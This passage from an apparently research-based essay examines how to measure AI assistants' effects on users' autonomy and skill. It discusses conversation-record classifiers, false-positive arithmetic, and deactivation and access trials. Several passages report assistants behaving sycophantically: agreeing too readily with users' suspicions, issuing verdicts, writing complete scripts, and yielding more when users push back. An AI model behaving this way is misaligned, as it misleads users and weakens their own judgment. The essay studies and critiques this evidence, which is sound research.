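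The choice of test problems also matters. In both fraction trials, one of the three test problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem, and the Turkish exam closely matched that day's exercises. People who had worked through the originals could do well from memory. To find out whether practice taught them anything more general, researchers need transfer problems, which require the same skill in an unfamiliar form. A transfer problem for fractions might involve scaling a recipe.

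Paying participants for right answers helps to separate ability from effort. But people are rarely paid to think for themselves outside a laboratory, and someone who could work out her own budget but never feels like doing it may still have lost some autonomy. A test that pays everyone can miss this loss, so researchers can randomise who is paid. If people who used the AI do worse than the comparison group only when unpaid, the groups differ in willingness rather than ability.

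The control group should also lose a tool before the test, preferably a useful one. Suppose one group practised with a chatbot and another with an answer key, and both did equally badly without them. The cause would then be easy access to answers, not anything specific to the chatbot. A third group could practise with a calculator and be tested without it.

These tests don't work if people secretly keep using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only lowered this to about 25%. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI during the test, which may not have been enough, since people took the study at home.

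### If the assistant will always be there

A critic could say that all these tests measure the wrong thing, as a test of long division would for an accountant. Turkish pupils scored more than twice as high as the control group while using GPT Tutor, and if they will always have such a tutor, that score may matter more than their score without it.

The critic is right about some skills. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz, partly because remembering syntax will matter less as AI writes more of the code. They tested whether people could find bugs, read code and understand the concepts behind it, since people need those abilities to supervise an AI that writes code.

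The objection fails most clearly when people need to check the AI's own work. Someone who can't follow a program can't tell whether the assistant got it right, and she can't settle her doubts by asking the same assistant. She could ask a second AI, which will be enough for many bugs. But both may miss the same bug, and if they disagree, she still has to decide which one to believe. This argument for unaided skill weakens as errors become rarer. GPT-4 got half of the Turkish problems wrong in 2023, but current assistants seldom fail at school maths, so unaided skill in that subject now needs a different justification.

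Liu and colleagues argue, for example, that children need to learn fractions before they can learn algebra. This is a good reason to protect practice in schools, but a weak one for the adults in their trials, most of whom will not go on to study algebra.

The objection also fails for abilities that people use before they open the assistant. A woman has to sense that something is wrong with her spending before she can ask about it. A man who wants to make up with his sister has to know what he is sorry for, and an assistant that supplies a reason hasn't helped him find his own. Persistence matters too, because an assistant can't practise the violin or sit through a hard conversation for someone. Nobody has shown that skipping fraction problems in a 15-minute study carries over to any of these abilities.

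Researchers could test the objection that a given skill no longer matters for supervising an assistant. They would let people practise with or without an assistant, measure their unaided skill, and then give everyone the assistant with a few errors planted in its work. If people with lower unaided scores caught as many errors as the others, the critic would have a strong case. If they missed more, access to the assistant would not have made up for what they had failed to learn.

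## Measuring from conversation records

Most experiments on AI and judgment last an hour or less and use problems that researchers chose. AI companies hold records of what millions of people ask about their own breakups, debts and jobs. These records can show people handing over decisions that no researcher would ask them to give up in an experiment. But if a man asks for a breakup text, the record will seldom show whether he sent it, or whether he could have written it himself two years ago.

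Sharma and colleagues searched conversation records for situational disempowerment, in which a user's beliefs become less accurate or their judgments and actions depart from their own values.

### How the study worked

The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they didn't read the conversations themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests to debug code. It also removed those in which users had harmful aims, because the researchers didn't think an assistant should empower such people. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.4% of the sample.

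Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales and wrote a short description of the behaviour in it. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers.

Three of the scales measure disempowerment potential, one each for beliefs, value judgments and actions. Under the guidelines, the model should consider how much is at stake, how confident the assistant sounds and whether the user pushes back. In one of the guidelines' examples of severe reality distortion potential, a user says he can predict Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and wants to invest his life savings, and the assistant calls his accuracy impressive. On the action scale, asking whether to send a message now counts as mild and handing over many decisions in different areas of life as severe.

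The other four scales measure "amplifying factors", which the researchers expected to make disempowerment more likely. These are vulnerability, emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Anthropic makes Claude and employed two of the four researchers.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
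|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
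| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Action distortion potential is the most common of the first three at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level. The wording of the scale may partly explain this. A single conversation seldom covers many areas of life, so even someone who asks Claude about everything could be rated moderate in each one.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In Anthropic's chart, the first figure is nearer 9.5%. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate. An assistant popular with programmers would therefore look safer than one popular with teenagers even if both gave identical relationship advice, so assistants need to be compared topic by topic.

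The group summaries suggest how the potential arises. With beliefs, the assistant mostly agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, and rarely invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. With value judgments, users nearly always asked for a verdict, for instance on whether they had been in the wrong. With actions, the assistant most often wrote a complete script.

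Conversations that scored higher on the amplifying factors usually also scored higher on disempowerment potential. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the same model rated both from the same text. If a user writes that the assistant knows better than he does, that statement is likely to raise his ratings for both authority projection and value judgment distortion. Personal answering styles similarly create false correlations between questionnaires.

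### How good the ratings are

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels for comparison. Opus matched the label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second measure is lenient because, on a four-level scale, a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level on everything except the severe cases.

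Because there was only one labeller, it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on a simpler question, whether a reply was desirable. An exact match rate of 74% on a four-level scale may be about as high as can be expected.

The screening model also made mistakes. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. If it did the same in the main sample, the true rates would be about an eighth higher, a small correction compared with the next one.

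The authority projection scale, which was meant to find users who submitted to the assistant, produced false alarms. Severe ratings were more common than moderate ones, which is odd for a severity scale. When the researchers looked at the groups, they found many users who instead wanted the assistant to call *them* "Master".

### Why most flags can be wrong

When people use a classifier to find something rare, false alarms can outnumber true cases even if the false alarm rate is tiny. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

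Suppose that 1 in 1,300 conversations truly has severe reality distortion potential. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of all other conversations (its specificity). Both accuracy figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for this study. In 1.3 million conversations there would be 1,000 severe cases, and the classifier would flag 900 of them. It would also flag 0.1% of the other 1,299,000, which is 1,299 conversations. The share of flags that are right would be

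$$\frac{900}{900 + 1299} \approx 41\%$$

The raw rate would be 2,199 flags in 1.3 million conversations, or 1 in 591, more than double the truth. A researcher who knew the classifier's accuracy could correct for this:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{raw rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, that gives (0.00169 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.00077, which is 1 in 1,300 again.

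Sharma and colleagues' figure of 1 in 1,300 is itself a raw rate, which limits how bad their classifier can have been. With a specificity of 99.9%, it would have wrongly flagged about 1 conversation in 1,000, more than it flagged in total. Its specificity must therefore have been above about 99.92%, but the true rate implied by their figure still depends heavily on the next decimal place. The table again assumes a sensitivity of 90%.

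| Assumed specificity | True rate, if the raw rate is 1 in 1,300 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 1 in 13,000 | 9% |
| 99.95% | 1 in 3,300 | 35% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 1,300 | 87% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,200 | 100% |

The higher figures are more plausible than they look, because the screening model had already removed most of the harmless conversations. Even if Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to about 0.7% of the conversations that reached it, overall specificity would still be 99.95%.

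The most likely mistakes are probably between neighbouring severity levels. If Opus rated just one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those would make up more than half of the severe flags for reality distortion. They would still belong in the combined count of moderate and severe cases, so the combined rate is more trustworthy than the severe rate alone.

Fifty labelled conversations are too few to show which row of the table is right. As a rule of thumb, a researcher who checks *n* harmless conversations and sees no false alarm can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 3/*n*. That is 6% for 50 conversations, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000. Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. With 200 of them, a researcher could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 7 percentage points, and a sample of unflagged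 conversations would give some idea of how many cases the classifier missed. Privacy is the obstacle to reading conversations, but users who rate a conversation share its text with Anthropic, so people could at least check the flags on those conversations.

### Signs of actual harm

A conversation with severe potential may do no harm, so where Opus found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Actions counted only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the assistant, for example by saying that an email the assistant wrote had backfired. Regret about a decision made before the conversation would not count.

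Opus found signs of actual action distortion in about 270 conversations (0.018%) and of actual reality distortion in about 720 (0.048%). It found no signs of actual value judgment distortion. Some users who had apparently adopted false beliefs then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most of them still held the beliefs at the end of the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never come back to tell the assistant. They are right about the missed cases, but false alarms raise the rates. The researchers tested these classifiers on only a handful of true examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones while they were searching for those examples. This makes a very bad classifier unlikely, but both kinds of harm are rare, and even a good classifier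 could be wrong about many of its flags when only one conversation in several thousand is a true case.

Even an accurate classifier can only find people who believed something false and got agreement from an assistant. It can't show whether that agreement changed what they did. A man who already believed his neighbours were spying on him might have confronted them whatever Claude told him.

### The rise over time

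Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so the researchers studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

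Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because it took several months and a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump. Users talked more about personal topics over the same period, but the rate also rose within those topics. People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models could also raise the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential without making any conversation worse. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about code that didn't work. A year later, the assistant is better at coding and there are only 100 such complaints. Users now rate 700 conversations a month, and 30 still have disempowerment potential, so their share has risen from 3% to 4.3%. In the real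 data, the share of rated conversations about software did fall.

The trend is a good reason to keep watching, but weak evidence that Claude was becoming worse for its users. To test this, researchers could give old and new models the same opening messages and compare the replies. They could also follow a fixed group of users over time.

### Why users liked the flagged conversations

Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. One explanation is that users misjudge their own interests. It is pleasant to hear that an argument was entirely the other person's fault, and any harm comes later. The other is that people sometimes want to defer. A woman worn out by a month of arguing with her sister may welcome a clear instruction and still be glad of it a year later.

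For beliefs, the first explanation looks stronger. Users who had apparently taken on false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, and hardly anyone who defers to an adviser wants to be misled. For decisions, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation. Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that action distortion had actually occurred, and Anthropic's summary presents this as ratings reversing once people have acted. But the classifier relied on signs of regret, so it was bound to pick out unhappy users and miss those who sent the assistant's message and were pleased with it.

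The higher approval of flagged conversations may also be partly due to timing. Approval of all conversations rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and flagged conversations were more common in the later months. If two-thirds of flagged conversations came from a period with 83% approval and one-third from a period with 75%, they would average 80.3%, against 79% for conversations spread evenly over both. This 1.3-point gap would appear even if users had no preference for disempowerment. The researchers found higher approval of flagged conversations in every topic, which rules out a simple difference between personal and technical conversations as the explanation, but the published comparison pools all the months.

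An experiment could separate the two explanations better than ratings can. Researchers could randomly give people either a reply that tells them what to do or one that helps them work out what they want, then ask how they feel about it immediately and a month later. If people liked being told what to do at first but not a month later, they had misjudged it. If they still liked it after seeing the alternative, researchers would need a good argument for calling it a loss of autonomy.

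Companies train assistants partly on what people prefer, so a preference for disempowering replies could make assistants more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training to predict which of several replies people would like best. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. When the preference model chose from more of these replies, the share of disempowering replies among its choices changed little. Training on those choices would not have pushed Claude strongly towards disempowerment, as training on raw thumbs up might, but it wouldn't have pushed Claude away from it either.

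### Scoring the assistant instead of the user

Some researchers score only the assistant's replies. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests how often assistants behave in ways that support human agency.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for mental health support. The researchers had five language models reply to clients' messages from 1,576 real counselling conversations between people. Trained reviewers then rated a sample of the replies for behaviours such as giving orders, jumping to solutions, asking closed questions and misreading feelings. The researchers kept the ratings of six reviewers, which matched the experts' ratings 79% of the time.

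The researchers combined the ratings into a risk score from 0 to 1. All five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages and between 0.48 and 0.57 on longer conversations. Over ten turns, all of them moved from open questions towards closed ones. In longer conversations, Claude and Meta's Llama had almost the same overall score (0.48 and 0.49). But Llama scored worse on patterns that might encourage dependence (0.69 against 0.59), and Claude scored worse on empathy (0.47 against 0.42). As with autonomy itself, a single average leaves out differences that might matter to someone choosing between the two.

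Nobody in the data could have suffered "cognitive atrophy" from the models' replies, because the clients had been talking to human counsellors and never saw those replies. Badawi and colleagues say plainly that they measured response patterns, not atrophy in users. Two of them repeat in an announcement, *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026), that they aren't diagnosing anyone. The term still sounds like something that happens to a person, so it will mislead people who read only the headline.

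Scores like these are useful because they are easy to calculate and repeat, and a company can produce them before it releases a model. They can't replace measures of users, because they record what the assistant did and not how it affected the person. Telling someone what to do may weaken their judgment, or it may get them out of a dangerous flat. GPT Tutor, which gave hints and withheld solutions, would probably have scored well on such a test, and in a trial, pupils who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had never had it. Other behaviours need the same kind of evidence before anyone treats a better score as a benefit to users.

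Companies publish figures on both their models' replies and their users, sometimes together. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80%. In the same document, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The reduction in undesirable replies doesn't mean that fewer users were attached.

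Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also mainly scores the model. Of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, 9% contained sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. This complicates the scale used by Sharma and colleagues, on which pushback counts as a sign that users are thinking for themselves, because a user may push back to get a more agreeable answer rather than because she has spotted a mistake.

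Anthropic used these findings to train newer models and reports that, in a difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The company also says it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

### From conversations to people

A rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations says little about how many people have a problem. Suppose that everyone has 200 conversations a year and that each carries the same independent risk. The share of users who would meet at least one case of severe reality distortion potential in a year is

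$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1300}\right)^{200} \approx 14\%$$

However, severe conversations are unlikely to be independent of one another, because someone who believes that the government is following him will probably raise it with the assistant in later conversations too. For a given number of severe conversations, the share of people affected falls quickly as more of those conversations come from the same people.

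| How the severe conversations fall | Users affected in a year |
|---|---|
| Independently | 14% |
| 5 to each affected user | 3% |
| 20 to each affected user | 0.8% |
| One a week to each affected user | 0.3% |

If 14% of users had one bad conversation a year, most would probably get over it, and the best remedy might be to improve the model generally. If 0.3% had one every week, a company would need to find those people and help them. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because they looked at each conversation in isolation.

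OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of whether signs of heightened attachment are concentrated among a few users. The company estimated that possible signs appeared in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of users in a given week. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025 and that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, which is about 25 messages per user per week. If the signs were spread at random across messages, about 0.7% of users would show them each week, roughly five times OpenAI's estimate. This implies that each affected user sent about five such messages. Some clustering is expected, since one emotional conversation contains several messages. The figures also come from different months, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change.

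Experimental evidence also suggests that people differ in their habits of delegation. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), researchers told one group to rely on an assistant as much as possible. Some participants used it for many tasks and others hardly at all, and the instruction raised average use only modestly. The paper interprets reliance as a fairly stable personal tendency. If that is right, the same people will repeatedly appear in the conversations that worry researchers.

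A random sample of conversations also gives heavy users more weight. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year is 100 times as likely to appear as someone who has 10. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic kept only one conversation per person, which cut a sample of 1 million conversations to about 639,000. This is fairer to light users, but it can't show how many people ever ask for guidance or whether they ask more often over time.

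To count people who are losing autonomy, researchers need each user's conversations over months, linked by a code that hides the user's identity. They could then see whether someone who used to bring their own draft now brings only the question. They would also need to ask the user why, since a new job or a baby could explain the change. Anthropic suggests studying user-level patterns and interviewing people after they receive guidance. In a pilot, it let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude usage data.

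Conversation records are even more informative when researchers also test what the person can do without help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* did this on a small scale with the board games Connect Four and Othello. People played one puzzle with an assistant and then similar ones without it. Those who explained their own reasoning to the assistant tended to do better afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.36), and those who asked outright for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, so differences in the quality of its answers are unlikely to explain these correlations.

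Correlations of this size are too weak for anyone to judge a particular user from a transcript. They also don't show that thinking aloud helps, because people who are good at a game may have more thoughts to share. The researchers excluded self-described skilled players and anyone who found the right first move alone and felt confident about it, but the remaining players could still differ a lot in talent.

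## Designing a study that can show cause

A transcript can show that a user asked outright for the solution, but not whether asking habitually has made her worse at finding solutions herself. To learn that, researchers need to compare groups that differ only in their use of AI, and to follow them in ordinary life for longer than a laboratory session. There are five main ways to get such groups.

| Design | Question | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
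|---|---|---|---|
| Random access: a lottery decides who gets an assistant | What does an offer of AI do to people who would otherwise lack it? | The control group doesn't get a similar assistant elsewhere | Usage records show plenty of AI use in both groups |
| Deactivation: researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop | What happens to current users when they stop for a while? | People really stop, and the payment changes nothing else | People break the rules or switch to another assistant |
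| Random encouragement: some people get a lesson, reminder or discount | What does AI do to people whom a nudge leads to use it? | The nudge works only through AI use | Scores change among people whose AI use did not |
| Staggered rollout: everyone gets AI, but at different times | What does getting it earlier do? | Early and late groups would otherwise have developed alike | The groups were drifting apart before anyone had access |
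| Outage or ban: access suddenly disappears | What do users do when they lose it without warning? | Nothing else changed at the same moment | The same "effect" appears among people who never used AI |

### Paying people to stop

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for fourteen days. The other 319, the control group, stopped for one day. This short break made it less obvious which result the researchers expected. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and the researchers checked participants' accounts for ChatGPT messages from any device, but they could have missed someone who used a different assistant on a phone. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the control group apparently kept to the rules.

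Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group (*p* = 0.028). The two-week group also met people in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10), while mood, general well-being and working time showed no clear change. Some people wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16.

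These effects are small and self-reported, and participants knew how long they had gone without AI. The two-week group could also earn a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the control group, and the extra money might have pafor an evening or two with friends. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on ChatGPT than the control group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference. The records are noisy, so this doesn't prove that anyone misreported, but it suggests that people who have just completed a digital fast may describe themselves a little too favourably.

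The outcomes bear on autonomy only indirectly. For example, a woman who asks her brother instead of ChatGPT whether she can afford a car may be less lonely without judging any more independently. Zhao and colleagues did measure felt autonomy and competence, using the self-determination questionnaire by Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues. Neither differed significantly between the groups at the end of the fourteen days, but both were 0.18 standard deviations higher in the two-week group two weeks later. If using AI had lowered these feelings, they should have risen while people were off it, not after they could use it again. The benefit may have taken time to develop, or people may have felt proud of having managed without AI.

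The experiment also provides little evidence about the people who depend on AI most. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 users, and only 1,250 met their conditions, which included being willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

No deactivation experiment seems to have tested users' unaided judgment or skill. Adding such a test would be fairly easy. Both groups could take one before the break and another at the end.

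### Giving people access

Trials that give people AI have more often measured skill. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 75 students in an American university course on mathematical proof access to an AI tutor after the first midterm exam, and made 78 others wait until after the second. Of the 75, 59 used it. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework between the exams, which they could do with the tutor, but 2.47 points lower on the second midterm, which everyone took without AI (95% confidence interval −5.60 to 0.66).

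Chen and colleagues correctly report no significant difference in exam results, but the trial was too small to distinguish a loss of the size observed from no loss. The gap was 2.47 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of marks on the first midterm. That is about as large as the loss among Turkish pupils who used GPT Base. Students could also use other AI tools for homework, so the comparison shows the effect of adding this tutor to whatever they already had.

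The random comparison ended once everyone had access. After that, each 100 additional messages a student sent to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm. Chen and colleagues recommend against using a chatbot as a tutor, partly because of this correlation. They adjusted for earlier marks and confidence, but a student who fell behind after the second midterm would probably have sent more messages and scored lower, even if the chatbot did no harm.

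Another trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), found a gain. Classes that used AI tools designed by their instructors improved on their historical results by 0.32 standard deviations more than control classes did (interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the scores came from supervised paper exams. The instructors may also have improved their teaching while designing the tools, which would explain part of the gain. Still, the result is evidence that AI can leave students better at working alone.

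Researchers have measured judgment less often than exam marks. One trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), comes closer to measuring judgment. It randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal questions with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. One of the main outcomes was intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one might be wrong. Comparing the three AI groups isolates the effect of the assistant's manner. A comparison with the no-AI group is harder to interpret, because that group had no task between the surveys, and twelve sessions of thinking about personal problems might change people even without AI.

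In workplaces, the usual opportunity is a gradual rollout. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the staggered introduction of an assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Software faults sometimes cut off its suggestions, which made it possible to see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the improvement grew with months of exposure, which suggests they had learned from it. But large outages were rare, the chats that came in during them may have been different from usual, and finishing chats faster doesn't necessarily mean handling them well.

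### Bans and outages

In 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. When Italian developers lost ChatGPT, their output fell by 6.4% relative to the others, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%.

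The researchers call the second figure a fall in skill acquisition. But a developer who pastes in AI-written code in a language she can't read would count as having acquired a skill, and would appear to lose it when the ban began. Finding out what she had learned would require a test.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied the same ban and found that less experienced Italian developers produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues, however, found that having it had helped beginners' productivity most. The main difference between the studies may be the period, since Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only a few days before and after the ban began. Results from a few days might reflect a burst of effort or the end of a project already under way. Four weeks give developers time to feel the loss, but also allow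 more time for other events to affect the results. Although there were tens of thousands of developers, only one country had a ban, so anything else that happened in Italy that month could look like an effect of losing ChatGPT. Some developers may also have got around the ban by using a VPN to hide their location, which would make the measured effect too small. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it was unlikely to matter much.

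Outages are shorter but happen repeatedly. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study whether AI leads small investors to trade alike. The study compares each five minutes of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, which removes the effect of the market's daily rhythm. This comparison can't isolate the effect of losing ChatGPT if other services fail at the same time. A fault at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world, according to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), so a change in behaviour that day could have come from any of those disruptions. An outage also lasts only minutes or hours, which is long enough to show that people miss a tool but not whether they can relearn to do without it.

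### Encouraging people to use AI

Few people will give up AI for a year, and researchers can't stop a control group from using free assistants. They can instead encourage a randomly chosen group to use AI, perhaps with a lesson or a paid subscription, and leave the others alone. Suppose that 40% of the control group use AI for their coursework and 65% of the encouraged group do, a difference of 25 percentage points. If the encouraged group then scores 0.05 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, the effect on those whom the encouragement moved to use AI is

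$$\frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.20$$

This is the same division as in the Illinois wellness trial. It gives the right answer only if the encouragement affects scores only through AI use, the encouragement doesn't lead anyone to avoid AI, and one person's use doesn't affect another's score. The answer applies to the quarter of people who used AI because they were encouraged to. It doesn't measure the effect on those who would have used AI anyway or those who still refused.

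The division also magnifies errors. If the lesson included general study advice that raised scores by 0.02, the effect of AI would be (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.25 = 0.12, not 0.20. Encouragement may also lead existing users to use AI more, and any resulting change in their scores would be wrongly counted as an effect on new users. Researchers can check for other effects of the lesson by giving it to students who have no access to AI. If their scores rise too, the lesson is raising scores through something other than AI use.

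### How many people a study needs

A study has 80% power if it would find a statistically significant difference 80% of the time when the true effect is a given size. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.10 takes about 1,570 people per group. An effect that small is a realistic target because it is close to the Army's gap in emotional fitness and the short-lived benefit of the English resilience lessons. Also testing everyone at the start reduces the number of people needed. If first and last scores correlate at *r*, researchers can multiply *n* by 1 − *r*².

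| True difference between groups | People per group | With a baseline test (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 174 | 89 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 801 |
| 0.05 | 6,279 | 3,202 |

These are the numbers who must finish. With 20% dropout, 1,570 becomes about 1,960.

The bottom row applies to the encouragement example. Encouragement changes AI use for only a quarter of people, so an effect of 0.20 on those people becomes a difference of 0.05 between the groups. Detecting that difference requires 6,279 people per group. If researchers could assign AI use and everyone complied, they would need 392 per group. The encouragement study has to be sixteen times as large because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the share of people who change their use.

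Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of 0.3. They could detect a difference of 0.10 in loneliness because they surveyed people repeatedly and adjusted for their starting scores. If the test was two-sided, the *p*-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045. With that precision, a true effect of 0.05 would reach significance only about one time in five, when the estimate came out at 0.09 or more. The loneliness effect may well be real, but a first estimate so close to the significance threshold is more likely to be too large than too small.

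### When nobody assigned the amount of use

Reports of randomised trials often include findings that don't come from the randomisation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the study, but there was no group without AI for comparison, and the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

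At a given amount of daily use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people assigned text. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. The researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment itself had affected, so these are not quite pure randomised results. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who used each for six minutes therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice, which brings back the selection that random assignment had removed.

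The finding most relevant to dependence is a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after adjustment for how they had started, but nobody had assigned them to spend more time. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier, and adjusting for his first-week score would not account for the breakup. Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that heavier use caused these outcomes, because heavier daily users did not benefit more from stopping.

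Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, came closer to assigning the amount of use. They asked one group to talk to an AI about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks and another to carry on as usual. The first group's attachment to AI rose considerably. But only 89 people in the first group and 60 in the second remained at the end, enough to detect medium-sized effects at best. The answers about autonomy are also hard to use. People rated whether they had "developed negative self-perception and loss of autonomy" because of AI, and someone who had experienced only one of these had no good answer.

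To test whether people act on an assistant's advice, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the AI personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The two groups did not differ in well-being at the follow-up.

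Those results rest on random assignment. The paper's more alarming finding is that people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice, but nobody randomly assigned the stakes. People may have followed the high-stakes advice because it was good. Those who followed advice also felt better afterwards, but so did those who followed tips about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues note that motivated people may be more likely both to act and to improve.

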